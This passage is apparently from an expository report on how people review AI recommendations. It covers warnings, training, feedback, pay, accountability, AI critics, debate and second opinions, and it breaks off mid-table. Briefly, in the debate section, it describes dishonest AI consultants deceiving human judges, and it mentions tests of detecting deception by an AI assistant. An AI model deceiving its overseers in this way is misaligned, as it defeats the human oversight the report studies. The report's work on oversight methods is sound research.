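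In the third experiment, the same warning raised detection by only three points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two results are still compatible. A rough pooled estimate of the effect is about nine points, with a 95% confidence interval from one to 16. Even nine points would be small compared with the accuracy people lost by using the AI. On the samples that the AI got wrong, people without it were right 96% of the time, and people who had it without a warning were right 65% of the time.

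Participants then judged 25 more samples with the AI switched off. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still misjudged 24% of the critical samples. The error rate was 15% for people who had read the warning and 6% for people who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped to protect people from absorbing the AI's bias, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group without AI. But the warned group didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either, and that comparison is the one that tests the warning. The second experiment supports their conclusion better. After the AI was switched off, the error rate was about 14% with the warning and 28% without it.

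### What an accuracy figure does to scrutiny

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy, but their evidence is thin. Students who read "20% wrong" did better than those who read "80% correct", though not significantly. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly only from students who saw no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted errors. Vicente and Matute also describe an experiment by Kim and Song that used the same two wordings. People who saw either figure were less willing to accept the AI's advice than people who saw none, and the wording made no difference.

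At the end of the first experiment, students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7%. Students who had read no figure estimated 22%, those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. The students with the most accurate estimates had followed the AI's errors most often, so knowing how often an algorithm fails is clearly different from knowing when it has made an error.

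An average accuracy figure doesn't show reviewers which kinds of cases an algorithm gets wrong. This AI was right on every sample of five kinds and wrong on every sample of the sixth, so its average accuracy of 83% didn't match its accuracy on any one kind. An insurer that knows its algorithm misreads handwritten claims should tell its reviewers, so they can check those claims more closely.

A single accuracy figure mainly affects how readily a sensible reviewer defers to the algorithm. By the same calculation as for the heart-sound experiment, a reviewer who is right on 80% of cases should expect an algorithm that is 80% accurate to be right in half of their disagreements. At 90% accuracy the share is 69%, and at 99% it is 96%. Publishing a very high figure therefore amounts to advising reviewers to defer, which is dangerous if the algorithm deteriorates, as it did in that experiment.

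The accuracy figure also has to apply to the cases the reviewer will see. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the AI was much less accurate on the sentences the routing rule sent to people than on the full set, so a reviewer who read the overall figure would defer to the AI far too much.

Warnings can also make people too distrustful. Gaba and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, found that people trusted a fair model less when it came with an explicit warning about bias. An organisation that attaches the same warning to every system may therefore make its reviewers doubt the good ones.

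### Naming the source of a recommendation

Telling people that a recommendation comes from an AI may affect how closely they check it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed score of five out of ten, which was always wrong. The work deserved eight in the harsh version and two in the lenient version. The page marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair score. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the score, and the other half read that an algorithm had.

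The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the five unchanged would be three points away.

| Version | Score from a colleague | Score from an algorithm | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's headline result, that the gap was 22% larger when the harsh score was labeled as an AI's, is based on the 0.30-point difference. That estimate adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. By either estimate, the label accounts for only a small part of the uncorrected error, because teachers left harsh scores well over a point too low even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake.

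The lenient result is harder to interpret because its interval includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version, although a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the two versions. It is too early to conclude that reviewers will catch an algorithm's generous mistakes as easily as a colleague's.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh result mainly to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability. However, teachers rated its ability only after grading the work, so they may have been justifying their grades. They also rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The effect appeared to be stronger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, but the intervals for some of these groups overlap.

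Every score in the experiment was wrong, so the results can't show how often teachers would reject correct scores, or whether the label affected their ability to tell correct scores from wrong ones or only their willingness to reject scores.

### Training people with a failing aid

Vicente and Matute's participants read about errors, but people can also experience them in training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used a process-control simulation in which an aid diagnosed faults and participants could check its diagnoses against other readings. Some participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others learned only that the aid could fail.

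People who had seen the aid fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. The comparison group knew that the aid could fail, so this is stronger evidence for practice than a comparison with uninformed people would have been. But the experiment had only 24 participants. A group that small can reveal a difference in checking, which each person does many times, more easily than a difference in how many people follow a rare wrong diagnosis. Checking also doesn't always prevent errors, since some people who open the right readings still follow the aid.

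A clear advantage of this kind of practice over a lecture is that the trainer can choose the errors. An insurer could show new reviewers the exclusions its algorithm tends to misapply, so that they learn what a mistake looks like as well as that mistakes occur. The training should also include plenty of correct recommendations. If the algorithm fails in half the training cases but only 2% of real ones, reviewers will start work much too suspicious, and may stop checking once they notice that few recommendations are wrong.

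### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians trained in AI literacy would still follow bad advice. They recruited physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, says the training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

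Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants chose to consult the suggestions. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%.

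The trial can't show whether the AI training helped, because all the physicians had taken the course. The 11.6-point difference measures the effect of the errors on trained physicians. To measure the effect of the course, the researchers would have needed a second pair of groups without it. If wrong advice had made untrained physicians do 20 points worse, for example, the course would have prevented nearly half of the harm.

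Zwaan and colleagues object that the result shows the effect of bad information in general, rather than a bias towards machines. This is a fair criticism of the name "automation bias". Physicians might have done just as badly if they had read the same mistakes in a textbook or heard them from a senior colleague, but the trial did not test this. The grading experiment in Greece did include a human source for comparison, and found that most of the uncorrected error remained.

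The objection matters less to a hospital that only wants to know whether its physicians will catch an AI system's mistakes. The lack of an unassisted baseline is a more serious gap for that purpose. If physicians would have scored 75% without the AI, the wrong suggestions did almost no harm, but if they would have scored 85%, the wrong suggestions account for the whole difference.

### A nudge on top of the training

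*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), from the same group, compared two ways of presenting the advice. The 72 participants were again physicians with AI training who could choose whether to consult the model, this time ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the six cases, the advice contained serious, deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the others also saw a "nudge", a prompt meant to steer people's behaviour without restricting their choices.

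The nudge had two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which gave physicians a general idea of what to expect. The second was an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light and based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the answers. The nudged group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), averaged across cases with wrong and correct advice. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was correct, it would have raised scores on the three cases with wrong advice by about 15 points. If it also made physicians doubt correct advice, the gain on those three cases must have been even larger. But some of the average gain could equally have come from a green light that reassured physicians about correct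 advice.

The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could only change the physicians' general readiness to accept advice. The traffic light could help them tell good advice from bad, provided it changed colour when the advice was wrong. The light therefore seems the more likely cause of the gain, though the trial can't establish this because it always showed the two together. The light also gives physicians output from other AI systems, so a hospital that only reminded physicians to be careful shouldn't expect the same improvement.

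### Feedback on how cases turn out

Reviewers could keep learning after training if they found out which recommendations had been wrong, but few experiments provide this outcome feedback. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. Only ten told participants the correct answer during the main task. The median experiment had 30 trials, and participants usually completed them in one session without practice.

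Berger and colleagues looked at synergy. They expressed it as Hedges' g, which here is the gap in performance, in standard deviations, between people with AI and the better of the two alone:

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model. Feedback was associated with an increase of 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) when people saw explanations, but there was no evidence that it mattered when they saw none.

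Feedback and explanations plausibly work together because feedback shows reviewers which explanations went with mistakes, and this helps them recognise similar mistakes later. If the insurer's reviewers learn only that the algorithm was wrong about a claim, they have one more reason to distrust it in general. If they also see that it relied on the flood exclusion in several of its mistakes, they can learn to check that exclusion.

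However, none of the 74 studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to go without, so the comparison is between experiments that differed in many other ways. It also depends heavily on one paper by Bansal and colleagues, whose experiments supplied 36 of the 65 results that Berger and colleagues list from studies with both feedback and explanations. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes synergy easier to achieve, and explanations did not improve their participants' accuracy even with feedback.

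Synergy can also rise because people accept more correct advice, even if they catch no more mistakes. The reanalysis therefore gives good reason to test feedback, but it is only weak evidence that feedback would raise the detection rate.

The number of errors also limits what reviewers can learn about an algorithm. Over 30 cases, an algorithm that is wrong 20% of the time makes six mistakes on average, and one that is wrong 5% of the time makes 1.5. One or two mistakes are too few to show that an algorithm is often wrong on a certain kind of case. Reviewers need feedback over hundreds of cases, or an organisation can supply extra examples by seeding errors. Practice may also improve reviewers' own judgement, as it seems to have done for the workers in the DeepMind fact-checking study.

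### When reviewers see the outcomes and still believe the algorithm

Even plentiful feedback can fail to reveal an algorithm's errors if reviewers' own decisions affect which outcomes they see. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. Both groups responded identically to the drug, so the AI's classification was worthless.

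In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked. Patients recovered 70% of the time with it and 20% of the time without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, it did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered either way. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, so 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second. The expected recovery rates in the table follow from the published averages:

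| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Working drug:** share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Expected recovery, treated or not | 65% | 48% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Useless drug:** share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Expected recovery, treated or not | 70% | 70% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

With the working drug, physicians treated more of the patients classified as "highly sensitive", so more of them recovered. Anyone who compared the two groups' overall recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was correct. To find the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered 70% of the time in both groups.

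When the drug was useless, the two groups no longer differed in overall recoveries, yet physicians still believed in both the classification and the drug. On average, they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they saw few cases from which they could learn how often such patients recovered without treatment. They saw about 16 treated patients in that group recover, compared with about eight in the other group.

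The experiments had no group that worked without the AI's classification, and none that received the same classification from a person. An earlier study by the same researchers found much the same pattern among members of the public, although it did not present the classification as coming from an AI. People may therefore have trouble learning from outcomes that contradict any authoritative label, not just one from an AI. Vinas and colleagues also accept that the physicians' deference was partly reasonable, since they knew nothing about the disease and might have assumed that someone had validated the system.

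Many review steps give reviewers feedback on only some decisions. A bank that follows its algorithm and refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its reviewers can discover that the algorithm was too generous but not that it was too strict. The bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, or have someone independently reassess them. It should also summarise the results for its reviewers, since even physicians who saw every outcome did not make the right comparison by themselves.

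### Paying people to be right

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants solved reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In one experiment, participants who received feedback on each problem and money for each correct answer rejected 42.3% of faulty AI answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who received neither.

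This is a large effect, although people still accepted the assistant's faulty answers more than half of the time. If people had detected more errors only because they lowered their criterion for rejecting answers, a false rejection rate of 5% would have risen to about 16%. They therefore became more discerning only if their false rejections rose by less than that.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of feedback. If people follow the assistant and then learn that its answer was wrong, they have a good reason to check the next one, whether or not they are paid to. This matters in practice because an employer can pay a monthly bonus but can rarely tell reviewers the right answer right after each decision. Pay on its own reduced overreliance in the maze experiments but did not eliminate it among the DeepMind fact-checkers.

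Pay can also change the reviewer's threshold directly. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus b for each error caught and loses a penalty f for each correct recommendation rejected. Someone who thinks a recommendation has a probability p of being wrong gains by rejecting it when:

p > f / (b + f)

If reviewers receive a bonus for each error they catch and no penalty for false rejections, they earn the most by rejecting everything. If the bonus is ten times the penalty, they earn the most on average by rejecting any recommendation with more than about a 9% chance of being wrong. An organisation that considers a missed error ten times as harmful as a false rejection would want reviewers to use that threshold. When errors are rare, a bonus for high overall accuracy rewards reviewers for accepting almost everything.

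### Holding people accountable

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone else, can motivate people without a bonus. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission with an automated aid than those who were not accountable.

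Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found a similar pattern among professional pilots. Those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment with assigned accountability is better evidence, though its participants answered to an experimenter for a single session rather than to an employer for years.

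An employer also has to decide what reviewers must account for. Vicente and Matute point out that people may follow an AI against their own judgement because they fear being blamed if they contradict it and are wrong. Suppose a hospital investigates every case in which a physician wrongly overruled the algorithm, but treats a wrong recommendation that the physician accepted as a software fault. Physicians can then avoid all blame by accepting every recommendation, so they will want stronger evidence before overruling the algorithm, and more errors will reach patients. To avoid this, the hospital would have to examine accepted errors as closely as mistaken overrides, and ask in both cases what the physician checked before deciding.

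## A second AI system that helps the reviewer

Warnings, rewards and accountability give reviewers a reason to look for errors, but reviewers still have to find them. An organisation can also provide a second AI system that does some of the looking. That system makes mistakes of its own, so every form of help can add an error as well as expose one:

| Form of help | How it might expose an error | How it might add one |
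|---|---|---|
| Critique: a list of possible faults | It points the reviewer to a passage worth checking | Some of the faults may be invented |
| Candidate answers: several possible answers, each with a reason | It includes a correct answer the reviewer had not considered | A wrong answer may come with the most persuasive reason |
| Subtasks: the case split into smaller checks | Each check is easier than the whole judgement | One wrong answer can spoil the conclusion, or the checks may leave out the real issue |
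| Second opinion: another verdict | Disagreement marks the case as doubtful | A mistake that both systems make looks confirmed |
| Debate: two systems argue opposite sides | One side's argument can reveal the flaw in the other's | The wrong side may argue better |

### A critic for computer code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to comment on faults in code written by ChatGPT. They needed difficult errors with known answers, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

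CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did alone, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. The resulting reviews covered serious problems much more fully than reviews people wrote alone, but also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs. They were about as complete as CriticGPT's own reviews and contained fewer false claims. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they contributed mainly by filtering CriticGPT's output.

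All the code in these tests contained a known bug, so the results can't show how often an invented bug would lead a reviewer to reject sound code. That risk grows with the length of the critique, because critiques with more claims contained more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between the two but did not know which setting was best.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

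The comparison exaggerates how much a critique helps with any one answer, because CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group, and people may tend to agree with a criticism they have just read. But the comparison still suggests that a critic can help an organisation choose which approved cases to check again.

### Two systems arguing opposite sides

A reviewer who reads a critique must judge alone whether it is fair. In a debate, a second system can answer the critique. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, correct or not. Consultancy resembles a recommendation with an explanation, so the comparison tests whether adding an opponent helps.

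*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that early experiments with debates of only one or two turns did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports better results from an experiment in which the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with a person (p = 0.04). Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time.

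When AI models replaced people as debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancy. The models of 2023 argued poorly for wrong answers, so a dishonest AI consultant was easier to detect than a dishonest human one. Later models may not have this weakness.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. People chose between two statements about a little-known technical subject, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They then read a three-round debate between two copies of the model and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while in a separate group that used consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

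This is evidence that a debate can correct misconceptions, but not that it makes people reliable judges. Based on the percentages, about 90 people appear to have judged the debates, so the final 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors above guessing and slightly more than one above the consultancy group's final score. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, people did no better with a debate than unaided.

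Combining several people's judgements after a debate looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing. An organisation that can assign several reviewers to one case should probably collect their votes separately.

### Second opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes three randomised experiments in which people saw second opinions alongside an AI model's recommendation. Some kinds of opinion, in some formats, helped people rely on the model more appropriately. But always showing a peer's opinion seemed to make people's decisions less accurate when the model was accurate and more accurate when it was less so. This would happen if the opinions mainly made people more willing to reject recommendations, since rejecting more of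 them helps only when many are wrong.

Several AI advisers can also put pressure on the reviewer to conform. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied too much on a panel of AI advisers when it was unanimous, and a dissenting minority reduced this effect. Unanimity deserves weight only if the advisers tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 10% of cases with two possible answers:

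| | Both right | One wrong | Both wrong | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Systems share most mistakes | 88% | 4% | 8% | 8.3% |

If the systems share most of their mistakes, their agreement is hardly more reliable than either system alone, but the reviewer can't tell this from the screen. Participants in the used-car experiment treated agreement between two verdicts from a single model as a reason to trust it. Mishra and colleagues propose varying whether the sources are independent and whether their agreement predicts a correct answer, to test whether people can respond to the difference.

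The second opinion can instead come from a person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. Across ten datasets on which the AI was right 77% of the time, this procedure was more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice. People who received advice rarely switched from their own answer to a correct one, whereas the second person tended to side with the AI when it was right.

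An organisation choosing between the procedures on accuracy would pick the one with a second person, even though it let more of the AI's errors through. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. People who received the advice themselves rejected it in 80% of such disagreements. If the first person would have spotted 60% of the errors alone, about 48% would be caught with advice (60% × 80%) and about 28% with a second person deciding (60% × 47%).

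### Three candidate answers, or a list of subtasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with a short explanation of each. On 122 questions where the model was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's own answer was right (p = 0.006) and 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.213). Participants tended to choose the first answer listed even when the second was correct.

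Xu and colleagues also had the model split questions into subtasks and send people the subtasks where its confidence was low. This seemed to help with reading comprehension but not with detecting deception by an AI assistant. When the assistant had been giving gardening advice, for example, the subtasks were about gardening, and none involved judging whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

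Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to fix both problems in a much larger study. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on subjects that included cultural facts, deceptive messages and unsafe plans for a household robot. They recruited 416 raters online and obtained three judgements of every question in each of three conditions, or 35,613 in all:

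- **Unaided.** Raters saw only the question.
- **Candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, supplied up to three possible answers with short reasons. They appeared in random order, and raters did not see how confident the model was in each.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, stated the overall aim, split the question into smaller ones and explained why each mattered. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the others blank.

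The researchers took the most common of the three raters' answers as the human answer. They then compared it with the answer that the helping model gave when it worked alone. Raters did not receive a separate recommendation to accept or reject, but the questions that the model got wrong show which of its errors people could have corrected. In this table, the last column follows from the other published figures:

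| Condition | All questions | Where the model was wrong | Where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Three candidates from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The figures for wrong answers measure how often people recovered from errors, which understates how often they detected them. If recovery is used as a proxy for detection anyway, the response criterion (c) rises by about 0.4 with either kind of help. Discrimination (d′) falls from about 0.4 to 0.2 with candidate answers and stays at about 0.4 with subtasks. People agreed with the model more often and became no better at recognising its mistakes.

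The judgements of robot plans suggest that assistance could reduce safety. Unaided raters correctly refused 89.7% of unsafe detailed plans, compared with 81.2% for raters with candidate answers and 84.9% for those with subtasks. However, assisted raters were better at approving safe plans.

### Why the help hid errors

Listing candidate answers can help people detect an error only if they pick the correct alternative when the model's top-ranked answer is wrong, and raters seldom did. Among raters who chose one of the listed answers in such cases, 11% chose the correct one when judging deceptive messages, and 16% did when judging which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both tasks had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. Raters couldn't see the model's ranking, so they were probably responding to the reasons it gave, which favoured the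 wrong answer.

The subtasks left raters with little independent work. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. On one question about chatbot replies, all three raters without subtasks chose the correct reply. The prefilled subtask answers favoured the other reply, and all three raters who saw them chose it.

Splitting a question into subtasks can also introduce an error that the model did not make. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer and 60 years after a Danish film producer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only the subtasks. The three raters each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director. Shi and colleagues selected these examples because the assistance had a large effect, so they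 don't show how often it goes wrong.

Results varied widely between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions that required a web search. The helping models had no web access, although the versions used for comparison did, so some of that loss may come from poor candidates rather than from excessive trust in good ones.

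### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons between conditions as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. In the robot dataset, 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements, while 43 supplied the judgements made with subtasks. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so they can't separate the effect of the help from the effect of the model.

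These are serious limitations, but a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Less able raters would probably have done worse on every kind of question, whereas the assisted raters did better on the questions the model got right. A randomised experiment could confirm that the assistance caused the change.

The screen design also biased one of the study's comparisons. Unaided raters typed their answers to the cultural questions in many formats, and the original software discarded 25.8% of those answers. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers given with subtasks, because that screen restricted the format. This difference produced most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset until the researchers corrected the error.

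### Choosing between the person and the model

An organisation could avoid some of this harm by collecting human and AI answers separately and choosing between them. On 12.7% of all questions, the unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would therefore have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, and human and AI answers. For each combination, they tried several routing policies and kept the one that scored best. These policies still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human or AI answers alone. Even that estimate is generous, because the researchers chose the best policy using the same test results. When they pooled all the test questions, the best policy for Sonnet and unaided raters scored about one point higher than Sonnet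 alone.

The rules failed partly because the models were often confidently wrong. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. Agreement among the human raters separated right answers from wrong ones even less well, at 64%. When Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times, a rule based on consistency used that answer without human input. On the unsafe robot tasks, this excluded 39 correct human answers.

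Assistance made it harder to choose which answer to use. People who worked with subtasks reported more confidence, so the routing rule selected their answers more often, even though they corrected fewer of the model's errors. Designers who combine assistance with routing therefore have to test them together.

### When a helper can expose errors

A useful helper has to be right on some of the cases that the first system gets wrong, and using a model from another company doesn't guarantee this. In Shi and colleagues' test, Gemini was right on only about 24% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Unaided raters were right on about 37% of them, even though they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. An organisation should therefore choose a helper by its accuracy on the first system's errors rather than its average accuracy.

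The reviewer also needs to be able to check the second system's flags. Suppose an insurer's algorithm makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims, and the second system flags 30 of those errors along with 95 correct recommendations. Only 24% of its flags are right. A reviewer who can't check them has to either follow them all and reject 95 correct recommendations, or ignore them all and gain nothing. If each flag cites a page that shows whether the recommendation is wrong, the reviewer can keep the 30 correct flags and dismiss the rest.

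Two of the more promising results came from experiments in which the second system assessed the first system's output instead of giving people another answer to adopt. In one, physicians saw traffic-light ratings, and in the other, chatbot users saw warnings. Neither experiment established that people became better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Splitting a review into parts can also work reasonably well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed legal cases one requirement at a time, with an AI recommendation on each. Unaided people were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. Assisted people caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. However, they still accepted some errors that unaided people had avoided.

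An organisation can test a possible helper cheaply before showing it to any reviewer, by running it on past errors and a sample of correct recommendations and comparing the share of each that it flags. If the helper flags both at about the same rate, its flags don't help identify the wrong recommendations. If it flags errors much more often, the organisation can then test whether reviewers recognise which flags are right.

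## Rare errors, workload and checks in live use

A feature that helps people detect errors in a good experiment can still fail in daily work. Participants in most experiments work for an hour or less and see an error every few cases. Reviewers who do this as their job may work for months, see one error in a hundred cases, and know from experience that the algorithm is nearly always right.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

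Most of the evidence on rare errors comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Training doesn't remove the problem, since the screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) also missed rare targets.

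Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, took the question into a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. Only about 0.3% of the hospital's screening cases normally showed cancer, and the additions raised this to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session. The last two columns follow from the published percentages, treating each decision to call a scan abnormal as a rejection:

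| Setting | Share of scans with cancer | Cancers found | Healthy scans called abnormal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily work | About 1% | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

In daily work, the radiologists needed to be more suspicious of a scan before they called it abnormal. On a rough calculation, the difference in c is about three times its standard error, while the difference in d′ is only about 1.4 times. Most of the missed cancers were visible. Of the 15 that radiologists missed in daily work, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

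Radiologists would have noticed if half their real patients had cancer, so the two settings had to differ in more than the share of cancers. The radiologists were also looking for disease rather than checking an algorithm's decisions, so the drop from 88% to 70% may not apply to reviewers. But it is further evidence that detection rates from tests where errors are common are higher than those in live use.

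A particular kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, an insurer's reviewers could be good at catching misapplied flood exclusions but miss an error that comes up once a year.

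People miss rare targets for several reasons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that observers can get into the habit of responding "nothing there" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. An undo button might help people correct hasty responses, and shorter sessions might help them stay attentive, but an organisation would have to test both.

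*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one group of researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Since slowing people down didn't help, adding a compulsory wait to a decision system may not help people catch rare errors either.

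Months of success make an algorithm's errors harder to detect, and so do reviewers' own mistakes. If an algorithm is wrong on 1% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, the reviewer notices one about every 167 cases. The reviewer takes the missed errors for correct recommendations, so the algorithm seems more reliable than it is. Reviewers can miss even a steep decline in performance, as most physicians did in the heart-sound experiment.

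### When eight rejections in nine are wrong

Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 1% are wrong. Reviewers with a detection rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 5% catch 60 of the 100 errors and reject 495 of the 9,900 correct recommendations. Only 60 of their 555 rejections are right, or about one in nine. The table shows how the same reviewers would do with other shares of errors:

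| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
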